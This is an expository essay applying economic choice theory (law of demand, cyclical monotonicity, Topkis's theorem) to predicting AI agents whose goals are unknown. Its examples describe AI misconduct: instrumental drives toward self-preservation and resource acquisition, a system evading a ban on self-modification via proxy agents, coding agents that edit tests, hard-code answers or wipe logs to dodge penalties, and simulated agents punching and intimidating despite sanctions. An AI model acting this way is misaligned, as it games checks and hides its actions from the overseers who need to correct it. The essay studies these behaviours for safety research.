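# What economics can predict about agents whose preferences are unknown, applied to advanced AI

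## The question and the concepts it needs

Economists often predict what people will do without knowing what they want. Auctions are a familiar example. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that an auctioneer can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how the human brain produces choice. The auctioneer also does not need to know what each bidder thinks the object is worth. Suppose bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the object at £100 then does best to bid £100. The only difference a lower bid can make is to lose the object when the price would have been below £100, and the only difference a higher bid can make is to win it at a price above £100. The same reasoning applies to any other valuation, so the auctioneer can expect every bidder to bid their own valuation without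 knowing what any of the valuations are.

AI systems now write and run code, manage inboxes and place trades for people who cannot be sure what those systems are aiming at. How much can anyone predict about such a system without knowing its aims? Economics has theorems about choice that hold whatever the chooser wants, and methods for predicting future choices from past ones. AI safety research has a separate argument, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means.

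### Preference, utility and choice

An agent *prefers* one outcome to another when it ranks the first higher. For example, a courier prefers the north road to the south road if she takes it whenever both are open. A *utility function* represents such a ranking by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes, such as 10 for tea, 6 for coffee and 0 for water. When the agent knows which outcome each choice will bring, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking.

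The gaps between the numbers begin to matter under risk. An *expected utility maximiser* picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For the drinker above, an even chance of tea or water is worth 5, so she takes the coffee at 6. Raise the chance of tea to 80 per cent and the gamble is worth 8, and she gambles. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identifies the agents that choose this way, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its four conditions:

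- Completeness: the agent can rank any two gambles.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: preferences shift smoothly as probabilities shift.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles leaves their ranking alone.

An agent that meets all four chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function.

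Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems will meet these four conditions. The usual argument that they will is that an agent which breaks the conditions exposes itself to sure losses. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this argument does not establish completeness. Drawing on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, they note that an agent with gaps in its ranking can avoid such losses by never accepting an offer it likes less than one it has already turned down. They add that exact maximisation is computationally intractable for many utility functions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts the sure-loss argument but assumes expected utility maximisation anyway. He calls this a substantive assumption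 about means-ends reasoning, and stresses that it leaves the agent free to rank final outcomes in any order. For AI, results that require only a consistent ranking are therefore better supported than results that require all four conditions.

*Comparative statics* is the study of how an optimal choice changes when a price, a constraint or another condition changes. For example, it covers whether an agent buys less computing time when the price doubles. *Revealed preference* is what an agent's choices show about how it ranks the options available to it. If a shopper takes coffee when tea is available at the same price, her choice reveals that she likes coffee at least as much as tea.

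### Three kinds of prediction

A *universal prediction* holds for every agent in a stated class, so a single counterexample within the class refutes it. One example is truthful bidding in the sealed-bid auction. Another is that an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss between A and B to whichever of the two it likes better, because the average of two utilities cannot exceed the larger one. We can predict this without knowing what A and B are or which one the agent likes better.

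A *statistical prediction* holds for most goals, given a stated way of counting or sampling them. Sellers rely on such predictions when they set prices. If a single buyer's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100, a price of *p* pounds sells with probability 1 − *p*/100 and brings in *p*(1 − *p*/100) pounds on average, which is greatest at a price of £50. The seller can use this calculation to choose a price but learns almost nothing from it about the particular buyer.

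Tarsney applies the same idea to goals. To represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants, he imagines drawing its utility function at random, subject to a symmetry condition: swapping the utilities among outcomes must give a goal exactly as likely as the original. Each such reassignment is a *permutation* of the goal. Suppose that one door leads to outcome *a*, while a second door lets the agent choose between *b* and *c*. There are six ways to assign the utilities 3, 2 and 1, and in four of them the best outcome lies behind the second door, so two-thirds of the goals favour that door. The random draw is the weak point, because training does not select goals at random. A result about most goals therefore applies to an actual AI system only if training does not happen to favour the exceptions.

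The remaining kind of prediction uses one agent's past choices to predict a new one. Suppose an expected utility maximiser prefers tea to water and has chosen coffee over a gamble with equal chances of tea and water. She must also choose coffee over a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of tea and a 60 per cent chance of water, since that gamble is worse than the one she refused. If the past choices are purchases made under a budget, economists can test whether they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), a no-cycles condition that holds exactly when some utility function explains the purchases. Predictions from past choices fail if the agent's preferences change before the new choice. This is a concern with AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites work that disputes whether large language models have stable preferences, as well as several experiments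 in which the models behaved much like expected utility maximisers.

### Instrumental convergence

The best-known attempt to predict the behaviour of AI systems with unknown goals is the thesis of instrumental convergence. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He defined a drive as a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim allows for exceptions, but he did not expect the drives to be easy to counteract. In the talk version, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he imagined designers who give a system a revulsion at changing its own source code. He suggested that the system would treat the revulsion as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building proxy agents to run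 the modified computations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes some instrumental values as convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. The ones he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to acquire resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

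Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence, and convergent means are among the few things we can still predict.

Instrumental convergence is a statistical prediction in the sense used above, though Bostrom gives no rule for counting the "wide range of final goals" it refers to. Later power-seeking theorems supply such rules. Bostrom's argument also moves from a means being useful to an agent pursuing it, which doesn't always follow, because a means can help with almost every goal and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. He acknowledges that agents without efficient technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to expand their resources. He also warns that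 convergence does not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a very capable agent could pursue a foreseeable aim by means that nobody had thought of.

### Why the preferences of AI systems are unknown

Current methods do not install a chosen goal in an AI system, so we cannot predict its behaviour simply by knowing which goal its engineers chose. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then adjust it in further rounds, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters would score highly. The reward is a number that the training process uses to alter the model, and it can diverge from what the designers wanted in two places.

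The reward may leave out something that matters. Hadfield and Koh compare it to a contract between a principal and an agent, which can never cover every contingency. The system may also learn something other than the reward. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a training course, a system that has learned to seek coins earns the same reward as one that has learned to seek the right-hand end, and they behave differently only when someone moves the coin. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, cautions against assuming that a trained agent adopts its reward as its utility function, and reports that no theory yet predicts the utility function from the training. Hadfield and Koh describe a stranger, real case in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to write security vulnerabilities into code. The model also began recommending that a user with marital troubles try hiring an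 assassin, which it had not done before.

An AI system can also acquire goals after training. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Levine, they got this goal from another AI agent, not a human. Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI system's preferences, in most settings, as conditional on its instructions. On this view, the agent to predict is the model together with its instructions, whatever their source.

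Bergemann and colleagues describe two readings of the phrase "AI preferences". On the literal reading, preferences are rewards, or whatever the system has come to optimise after many rounds of reward. They are then a fact about the system that researchers might one day find by examining its internal workings. On the as-if reading, the phrase is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are consistent and stable enough, an observer can represent them as maximising some utility function, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to one. Economists usually treat shoppers this way, and the theorems of choice require nothing more. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent, which would make the as-if reading fit them better.

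### The triviality problem

The as-if reading is open to an objection. If a utility function merely summarises behaviour, perhaps some utility function summarises any behaviour whatever. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that one does. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action. Define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is the action the agent would in fact take after *h*, and 0 otherwise,

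and add up the values over time. Over *T* steps the agent scores *T*, the highest total possible, and any departure from its actual behaviour scores *T* − 1 or less. The agent therefore maximises *U* perfectly, whatever it does. A creature that only twitches passes the test. So does an "agent" that does nothing at all, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe.

Shah disputed the argument that a superintelligent system would avoid sure losses, that people should therefore model it as an expected utility maximiser, and that it would therefore be dangerous. The function *U* undermines this argument because it fits the twitching creature without giving it any reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) concedes more generally that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when it applies to histories of actions. Grace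 (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the coherence arguments still create a pressure towards goal-directedness. Such a pressure could be real and important even though no theorem guarantees its outcome.

An expected utility maximiser should never prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain. Yet a parent with one sweet and two children may well prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. The parent can reply that "Ann gets the sweet after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the sweet because I picked her" are different outcomes, in which case the preference breaks no rule. This reply is always available when outcomes are whole histories, so the rule then excludes no choices and can't help predict them.

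Counting goals does not help either. For example, a machine might press one of two buttons ten times, with a utility function over the complete record of its presses. Whichever button it presses first, 512 records remain possible. If every permutation of the utilities is equally likely, each button is the best first press for half of the goals. This holds even if the right button also cuts the power to the rest of the building, because the utility function depends only on the presses.

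A prediction therefore needs some restriction on what the agent cares about. In the auction, the bidder must care only about the object and the money; a bidder who most wants to write down a prime number will not bid £100, because 100 is not prime. Tarsney's agents care only about which of a finite set of final outcomes they reach, not how they reach it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds the restriction into its measure. It models the behaviour to expect under a given utility function, or a class of them, and scores a system's goal-directedness relative to that choice.

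For AI systems, any such restriction is a claim about what training has produced. Training that scores only end results gives some support to the usual restriction, because a system that trades in circles will score badly. But much current training also scores conduct. Developers who teach a chatbot to refuse certain requests reward the refusal itself, regardless of its consequences. A system trained this way may come to care about its own actions in ways that a utility function over end results cannot express.

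## How choices respond to prices and penalties: the law of demand

People buy less of something when its price rises, which economists call the law of demand. They can prove versions of this law for every consistent buyer, whatever the buyer wants. Nearly the same proof applies to an AI system that loses reward for doing something. The proof assumes almost nothing about the system's aims, but the system must treat the price or penalty as a loss.

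### Compensated price changes

Suppose a shopper faces a list of prices *p* and buys a bundle *x*, which is a list of quantities. The bundle costs *p*·*x*, the sum of each price times the matching quantity. Prices then change to *p*′, and someone adjusts her income to *p*′·*x*, just enough to buy her old bundle at the new prices. Economists call this a *compensated* price change. She then buys a new bundle *x*′.

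She cannot spend more than her new income, so

*p*′·*x*′ ≤ *p*′·*x*.

Her choices also imply that the new bundle was no cheaper than the old one at the old prices:

*p*·*x*′ ≥ *p*·*x*.

To see why, suppose *x*′ had been cheaper. She could then have bought *x*′ and had money left over, yet she bought *x*. If she always has some use for extra money, she must strictly prefer *x*. But after the change she could still afford *x* and bought *x*′, so she likes *x*′ at least as much. She cannot hold both rankings. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the compensated law of demand:

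(*p*′ − *p*)·(*x*′ − *x*) ≤ 0.

If only the price of bread has risen, every other term is zero and she does not buy more bread. If several prices have changed, the law restricts only the sum, so she may buy more of one good whose price rose slightly. The proof doesn't depend on a particular utility function, so the result holds for all of them. The same reasoning limits what she can buy at prices nobody has tried yet, and it can be used to test whether she is consistent. Peck (2004) points out in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* that two purchases can be enough to show that a buyer is inconsistent if the price change between them is compensated.

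### Giffen goods and income effects

Without compensation the law can fail, because a price rise also makes the shopper poorer. Suppose she has £33 a week, needs 21 meals and, once she has those, wants as many as possible to include meat. A bread meal costs £1 and a meat meal £3, so she buys 15 bread meals and 6 meat meals. If the price of a bread meal rises to £1.50, her old plan would cost £40.50, so she buys 20 bread meals and 1 meat meal, the best she can do with £33. She buys more bread when it becomes more expensive, even though her preferences are consistent. Economists call bread a *Giffen good* in this case. If someone raises her income to £40.50, she goes back to 15 and 6, as the compensated law allows.

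An AI agent with a fixed computing budget could behave in the same way. If it has to process a set number of documents and uses an expensive model for as many as it can afford, a rise in the cheap model's price could make it use the cheap model for more of them.

The problem disappears if an extra pound is worth the same to the shopper however many pounds she has. Her utility is then *v*(*x*) plus the money she keeps, where *v* can be any function of the bundle. Economists call such preferences *quasilinear*. At each set of prices she prefers the bundle she bought to the one she bought at the other prices:

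*v*(*x*) − *p*·*x* ≥ *v*(*x*′) − *p*·*x*′

*v*(*x*′) − *p*′·*x*′ ≥ *v*(*x*) − *p*′·*x*.

Adding the two lines cancels the unknown *v* and again gives (*p*′ − *p*)·(*x*′ − *x*) ≤ 0, this time with no adjustment to her income. Brown and Calsamiglia (2014), in *Alfred Marshall's cardinal theory of value*, trace the assumption to Marshall's *Principles of Economics* of 1890, in which consumers have no explicit budget limit and the value of money is constant. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for small purchases. Sákovics (2012), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, proves that if the value of money may vary from one purchase to the next, the quasilinear model fits exactly the same purchases as the ordinary one, so the assumption adds no restriction. He adds that the value of money is roughly constant over short periods.

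### Rewards and penalties in place of prices

Developers rarely charge an AI system money, but they can attach rewards and penalties to what it does. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of an objective of its own, which nobody else knows, and an added reward. Let *f* list how often the agent expects to visit each state, where a state is a situation such as "the agent has edited the test file". Let *R* list the reward for one visit to each state, so that the added reward comes to *R*·*f* in total. Finally, let *W* be the value of the agent's behaviour by its own objective. When the rewards change from *R* to *R*′, its behaviour changes from one with values *W* and *f* to one with values *W*′ and *f*′. Both ways of behaving were open to it each time, so

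*W* + *R*·*f* ≥ *W*′ + *R*·*f*′

*W*′ + *R*′·*f*′ ≥ *W* + *R*′·*f*.

Adding these removes *W* and *W*′:

(*R*′ − *R*)·(*f*′ − *f*) ≥ 0.

A reward acts as a negative price, so the inequality points the other way. If the only change is adding a penalty to one state, the agent visits that state no more often than before.

For example, a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. Under its own objective, editing the tests is worth 10 and fixing the program is worth 7, so it edits the tests. A penalty of 2 on editing lowers its value to 8, so the agent still edits. A penalty of 5 lowers it to 5, so the agent fixes the program instead. The reward for editing changes by −5 and visits to the penalised state change by −1, so the inequality holds: (−5) × (−1) = 5 ≥ 0. The penalty could not make the agent start editing, whatever values it assigned to the two options, because it would have to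 value fixing at least as much as editing without the penalty and then switch to editing once editing was worth 5 less.

The agent's objective can be anything, even one of Shah's trivial functions that assign value to a complete history of twitches. Such functions make predictions about behaviour under a single set of conditions empty, but this prediction is about how behaviour changes when *R* changes and the objective stays the same. The proof fails if the penalty also alters the objective, or if the agent values being penalised, because *W* then no longer cancels.

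If the agent gives less weight to later rewards, the result holds only if *f* discounts later visits at the same rate, and the undiscounted number of visits can rise. For example, an agent that halves the weight of each successive step might replace one visit now, with weight 1, by visits two and three steps later, with weights of 0.25 and 0.125. The number of visits rises from one to two, but their discounted total falls from 1 to 0.375. The inequality also describes an agent that already counts *R* among the things it maximises, whereas a training reward changes the agent. The same algebra applies to a training process only if that process finds the behaviour with the highest score under each reward schedule, which real training usually does not.

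### The size of the response and the choice of substitute

A developer who does not know the values 10 and 7 cannot tell whether a penalty of 2 or 5 will be enough to change the agent's choice. Any response, from no change to complete abandonment of the penalized action, is compatible with the law of demand.

She also can't tell what the agent will do instead. Suppose the coding agent's third option is to write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the work. If this is worth 9, the penalty of 5 on editing the tests makes the agent switch to this trick rather than the honest fix. The inequality still holds, because only the penalised state contributes a non-zero term.

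In a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure and some of which she cannot. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with weak incentives or a flat wage. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports a similar shift in a simulated town of AI agents. In one run, the rules allowed a limited number of intimidations and blocked the rest. Once the agents had used up the allowance, they switched to punching.

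### Cyclical monotonicity

Observing the agent under three reward schedules can reveal more than comparing the schedules in pairs. Suppose it produces visits *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ under *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃. Under *R*₁ it could have behaved as it did under *R*₂, under *R*₂ as it did under *R*₃, and under *R*₃ as it did under *R*₁. Adding the three inequalities removes the unknown objective:

*R*₁·(*f*₁ − *f*₂) + *R*₂·(*f*₂ − *f*₃) + *R*₃·(*f*₃ − *f*₁) ≥ 0.

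The same argument works for a cycle of any length. The condition that every such sum is at least zero is called *cyclical monotonicity*, and for a cycle of two it is the law of demand. Brown and Calsamiglia report that a buyer's purchases satisfy the price version of this condition exactly when some quasilinear utility function explains them, so quasilinear utility places no further restrictions on purchases.

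Jean-Charles Rochet used the condition to answer a designer's question in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). The designer faces agents of several types, each with different preferences, and cannot tell which type she is dealing with. She has decided which action each type should take. Can she attach payments to the actions so that every type chooses its own? Suppose there are three types and three actions, with these values before any payment:

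| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (should take A) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Type 2 (should take B) | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Type 3 (should take C) | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Any two types pass the test, but all three together fail it. Types 1 and 2 get a total of 6 from their own actions and only 5 if they swap, while all three types get a total of 9 from their own actions and 15 if each takes the next type's action. No payments can get every type to take its own action, because A would have to pay at least 2 more than B for type 1, B at least 2 more than C for type 2, and C at least 2 more than A for type 3.

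Rochet's theorem is that suitable payments exist exactly when no cycle of types could gain in total by passing their actions round. Rochet (2024) stresses in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* that quasilinearity is the only assumption about preferences. One direction of the proof is the addition just carried out. The other requires constructing the payments. Let *w*(*i*, *j*) be what type *i* would gain, before payments, by taking type *j*'s action instead of its own. The payment for *i*'s action is the largest total gain along any chain of types that starts at *i*. This maximum exists because no cycle has a positive total, so repeating a cycle never increases the gain. One possible chain goes from *i* to *j* and then follows *j*'s best chain, so *i*'s payment is at least *w*(*i*, *j*) plus *j*'s payment. Type *i* therefore gains nothing by switching to *j*'s action.

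Checking pairs is enough when the types can be ranked on a single scale and higher types will always pay more for the next unit. Rochet observes that most applications lack such a scale. The possible objectives of an AI system probably lack one too, so a reward scheme that passes the check for every pair of objectives may still fail.

Bergemann and colleagues extend Rochet's theorem to AI agents whose abilities and information are unknown along with their preferences. In their model the agent reports its type, then privately learns something about the world, and then acts, so it can lie about its type and then disobey the instructions meant for the type it claimed to be. Their condition has two parts. First, within each report, no cycle of private signals may yield a total gain from using the action meant for one signal after receiving another. Second, across reports, no cycle of types may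 yield a total gain from false claims, taking into account what each type would do after its lie. The second part covers only possible lies, since a more able agent can pass for a less able one but not the reverse. Rochet's theorem is the special case in which every agent has the same actions, can claim to be any type and learns nothing before acting.

With finitely many types, signals and actions, a computer can quickly check whether any rewards would support a given plan of behaviour. Finding the best plan is harder, and Bergemann and colleagues offer no fast general method for doing so. Their result, like the simple reward version of the law, depends on the agent adding the reward to its own payoff.

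### Random buyers and whole markets

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that buyers can obey the law of demand on average even if they don't have stable preferences. Suppose each buyer spends a random share of an income *I* on a good with price *p*, and the rest on other goods. If the average share is one-half, the average purchase is *I*/(2*p*), which halves when the price doubles.

Peck simulated this on a spreadsheet with an income of 100. Of the 14 buyers he lists, 4 bought less when the price fell from 2 to 1, but average purchases across the sample rose from about 23 units to 43. At a price of 4, the average was about 15. The average also obeys the compensated law if there are enough buyers. In Peck's simulation, a group of ten violated it and a group of fifty did not. Peck shows that any distribution of spending shares works, not just the even spread of darts, as long as it has a mean and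 does not shift with prices or income.

Becker's argument depends on the buyer's budget. When the price of onions rises, a given sum buys fewer onions at most, and this limits even shoppers who choose at random. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes from this that market behaviour depends on the constraints that institutions impose, however buyers make their decisions. An essay at Econlib notes that the argument works only for constraints that change the set of available options.

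A cap on an AI agent's computing budget limits what it can do, so the cap can reduce the agent's average use of a tool that uses a lot of computing, even if the agent chooses haphazardly. A penalty in reward leaves every action available, so it may not change such an agent's behavior. For example, a coding agent that flips a coin to decide whether to edit the tests or fix the program will still do so after a penalty is added for editing the tests.

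It also follows that buying less when prices rise is poor evidence of rationality. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that use Becker's random buyers as the rival hypothesis to rational choice. It argues that Becker gives only weak support to economists who defend the rationality assumption by saying that people behave "as if" they were rational.

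Rational buyers do not guarantee an orderly market, even though irrational buyers can produce one. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this in the early 1970s. Their theorem concerns *excess demand*, the total amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already own. Suppose a rule assigns excess demands to prices, is continuous, depends only on relative prices and makes the total value of excess demand zero. For any such rule, there is an economy of perfectly consistent consumers whose excess demand follows it exactly, as long as no price gets too close to zero. Excess demand for wheat can therefore rise whenever the price of wheat rises. This can happen because a higher price makes people who own wheat richer and everyone else poorer, and nobody is compensated for the change.

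When there are no income effects, each buyer satisfies the inequality (*p*′ − *p*)·(*x*′ − *x*) ≤ 0, and so does total demand. Brown and Calsamiglia prove that if each buyer's demand is cyclically monotone, total demand is too. The same reasoning applies to the combined behaviour of AI agents under a common schedule of penalties, but only if one agent's behaviour does not alter another's options or objectives, a condition that usually fails when many agents interact.

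Another reason for caution about markets of AI buyers is that Becker's averaging relies on individual quirks cancelling out, and theirs may not. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews early evidence that AI buyers' choices are more alike than human buyers' choices, and that updating a model can shift market shares substantially. If a thousand purchases by copies of one model share the same quirk, we learn little more from them than from a few purchases.

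### Shopping agents

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 language models as shoppers in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent looked at two products of the same kind in an online shop and put one in its basket. The prices differed by at most 50 per cent, and in most trials the agent knew nothing about the user's tastes. Thirteen of the 17 models preferred the cheaper product by a statistically significant margin. For these models, being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by 15 to 34 percentage points. When the two products had the same customer rating, price mattered far more for many models, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper one by 93 points.

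The law of demand concerns what happens when the price of a given product changes, so a preference for cheaper products is, on its own, only loosely related to it. The most relevant trials are those in which the researchers edited the web pages to give both products the same price as well as the same rating. The preference for the product that had been cheaper largely disappeared, which shows that the agents had been responding to the price itself and not to some other feature of cheap products. Since the agents had no budget to run down, income effects could hardly arise, and the results should be compared with the quasilinear version of the law.

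Most of these models responded in the direction the law predicts, but the size of their responses would have been hard to guess. In a follow-up test, even making one product twice as expensive as the other had only a modest effect on the choice, as though the agents checked which product was cheaper but gave little weight to the size of the difference. Thirty human participants given the original choices favoured the cheaper product by only 9 points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4.1 Nano hardly responded to price and instead favoured whichever product it saw first by about 90 points.

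The experiment also shows that price predictions depend on other conditions staying fixed. Adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" shifted the choices of most models even when prices and ratings were equal. A sentence about the user's priorities could make one feature dominate the decision. Anyone comparing an AI shopper's purchases before and after a price change therefore needs to know that its instructions and the wording of the page stayed the same.

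### An agent that sanctions did not deter

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied penalties in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model but with different personal profiles. The agents could talk, work and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Punching and intimidation earned them Influence, which raised their pay. In five runs, a report of a crime led to a sanction only with a probability taken from police statistics in New South Wales. In five others, a signed record of every action showed whether the crime had happened, so a report of a real crime always led to a sanction.

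One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes in these ten runs and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn.

Committing another crime after a sanction does not refute the law, which is about how behaviour differs between two schedules of penalties. Being punished under a schedule already in force does not raise the expected penalty for the next crime, so an agent that had taken the risk into account from the start would carry on as before. Carrying on also made sense because the gain from a crime exceeded the expected penalty. By the researchers' rough calculation, an intimidation earned 80 Influence and a sanction took away 210. With about one crime in three reported, the expected penalty was about 69 where proof was certain and 34 where it depended on witnesses.

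Comparing the two schedules gives a better test. The nine other agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. The published totals imply that Anchor's count also fell, from 126 to 107. The law of demand predicts both declines, but they rest on five pairs of runs, and in one pair total crimes rose. The agents' prompts also stated how certain proof was, so the agents may have responded more to that statement than to the record.

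An earlier study in the same town is harder to reconcile with the law of demand. Agents there could report crimes only at the police station, and few did. Anchor committed 152 crimes in the runs without enforcement and about 250 under each of the two kinds of enforcement, while the other agents' crimes fell from 39 to 18 under one kind and 9 under the other. The counts ranged from 2 to 123 between runs with identical rules under one condition, so the rise may be due to chance. If further runs showed the same rise, it would suggest that enforcement made crime more attractive to Anchor.

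Anchor's profile and written reasoning give some independent support for this. The profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a setback. The sanction may give such an agent a benefit that offsets the lost Influence, so the proof no longer applies. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that deterrence in AI agents may depend more on what an agent has been told it wants than on what happens to it.

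It is plausible here that the agent did not want to avoid the penalty, but giving that explanation for every failed penalty would make the law impossible to refute. An experimenter can avoid this by first testing separately whether the agent will give something up to avoid the penalty, and only then varying the penalty and watching the behaviour. Nobody did this with Anchor, so the experiment does not refute the law. It does show that a designer cannot assume an agent will want to avoid an official punishment.

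### When penalties cannot be enforced

Even an agent that dislikes a penalty will ignore it if it is never enforced. Economic models of a principal who hires an agent usually assume that a court will enforce their contract. That assumption could fail for AI systems capable enough to evade or overpower the institutions that enforce contracts. One reply is that people would stop using AI systems once they found their agreements unenforceable, but this is reassuring only if they find out while they can still stop. Another reply is that "contract" is a metaphor here, since developers set the rewards themselves and need no court, but they still need to observe what the system has done and keep control of the rewards.

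Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran a version of their town in which one organisation controlled the only record of events and cheated. The agents were still told in their prompts that a reported crime would be proven. The cheating organisation let through 71 crimes by its own agent and upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. All 55 of its false reports against innocent agents succeeded. The experimenters scripted the cheating, but the result shows how far the penalties in force can differ from the published ones.

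An agent that can conceal its actions creates the same gap by itself. Suppose the coding agent can edit the tests and then wipe the log, and that the extra step reduces the value of editing from 10 to 8. If the developer penalises every logged edit by 5, an edit left in the log is worth 5 to the agent, fixing the program is worth 7, and editing the tests and wiping the log is worth 8. Recorded edits fall to zero, as the law predicts, but the agent still edits the tests.

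## Which way a choice moves when conditions change: monotone comparative statics

The law of demand covers changes in the price of what an agent buys or in the penalty on what it does. Developers will also want to predict the effects of other changes, such as whether an AI agent acquires more computing power when its task gets bigger or when it has a year to finish instead of a day. Economists can often work out which way a choice will move without knowing the agent's objective, as long as they know whether the change makes a higher choice more worthwhile relative to a lower one.

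The traditional method uses calculus. Suppose an agent picks *x* to maximise *b*(*x*, θ) − *c*(*x*), where *b* is the benefit, *c* is the cost and θ is some outside condition. At a smooth optimum the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, and differentiating that equation gives

d*x*/dθ = *b*ₓθ / (*c*″ − *b*ₓₓ),

where *b*ₓθ is the rate at which the marginal benefit rises with θ. If each extra unit adds less benefit than the last and costs at least as much, the denominator is normally positive, and *x* rises with θ whenever *b*ₓθ is positive. Wolitzky, in *Monotone Comparative Statics, with Applications to Producer Theory*, objects that the result doesn't need these assumptions about curvature, and that they suggest the wrong explanation for it. Nobody could check them for an AI system with an unknown objective anyway.

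### Increasing differences and Topkis's theorem

A second lorry is worth more to a haulier in a busy month than in a quiet one. If it brings in an extra £500 in the quiet month and £900 in the busy one, the haulier's profit has *increasing differences* in lorries and business. In general, an objective *f*(*x*, θ) has increasing differences if, whenever *x*ᴴ > *x*ᴸ and θᴴ > θᴸ,

*f*(*x*ᴴ, θᴴ) − *f*(*x*ᴸ, θᴴ) ≥ *f*(*x*ᴴ, θᴸ) − *f*(*x*ᴸ, θᴸ).

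The choice and the condition are then complements. Topkis's theorem is that the optimal choice does not fall when θ rises, apart from ties.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be optimal at θᴸ and *x*′ at θᴴ, and suppose the choice has fallen, so *x* > *x*′. Since *x* was optimal at θᴸ,

*f*(*x*, θᴸ) − *f*(*x*′, θᴸ) ≥ 0.

By increasing differences, the gap is at least as large at θᴴ, so *x* is at least as good as *x*′ there too. But *x*′ is optimal at θᴴ, so the gap there must be zero. The gap at θᴸ is no larger and not negative, so it must be zero as well. The choice can therefore fall from *x* to *x*′ only if the agent ranks them equally under both conditions.

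The proof uses no derivatives, so *x* can be a whole number of machines or a yes-or-no decision.

### Computing power with an unknown benefit

Suppose an AI agent buys *x* units of computing power at a cost of *c* each. It gets a benefit *B*(*x*) that nobody else knows, and it maximises *B*(*x*) − *cx*. Its gain from buying *x*ᴴ units instead of *x*ᴸ is

*B*(*x*ᴴ) − *B*(*x*ᴸ) − *c*(*x*ᴴ − *x*ᴸ).

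When *c* rises, this gain shrinks whatever *B* is, so the agent buys no more computing power than before. This is again the law of demand for a single good.

Now let the task have a scale *s* that multiplies the benefit, so that the agent maximises *sB*(*x*) − *cx*. The gain from the larger purchase becomes

*s*[*B*(*x*ᴴ) − *B*(*x*ᴸ)] − *c*(*x*ᴴ − *x*ᴸ).

If more computing power always brings more benefit, the term in square brackets is positive and the gain grows with *s*. The agent then buys at least as much computing power for a bigger task as for a smaller one.

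For example, suppose the benefits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 units are 0, 2, 12 and 13. The second unit adds far more than the first, so the calculus method's assumptions fail, but the predictions still hold. At a cost of 3 per unit, the agent buys 2 units, for a net benefit of 6. At a cost of 7, it buys none. If the cost stays at 3 and the scale of the benefits rises from 1 to 4, it buys 3 units, because the net benefit is 43, compared with 42 for 2 units.

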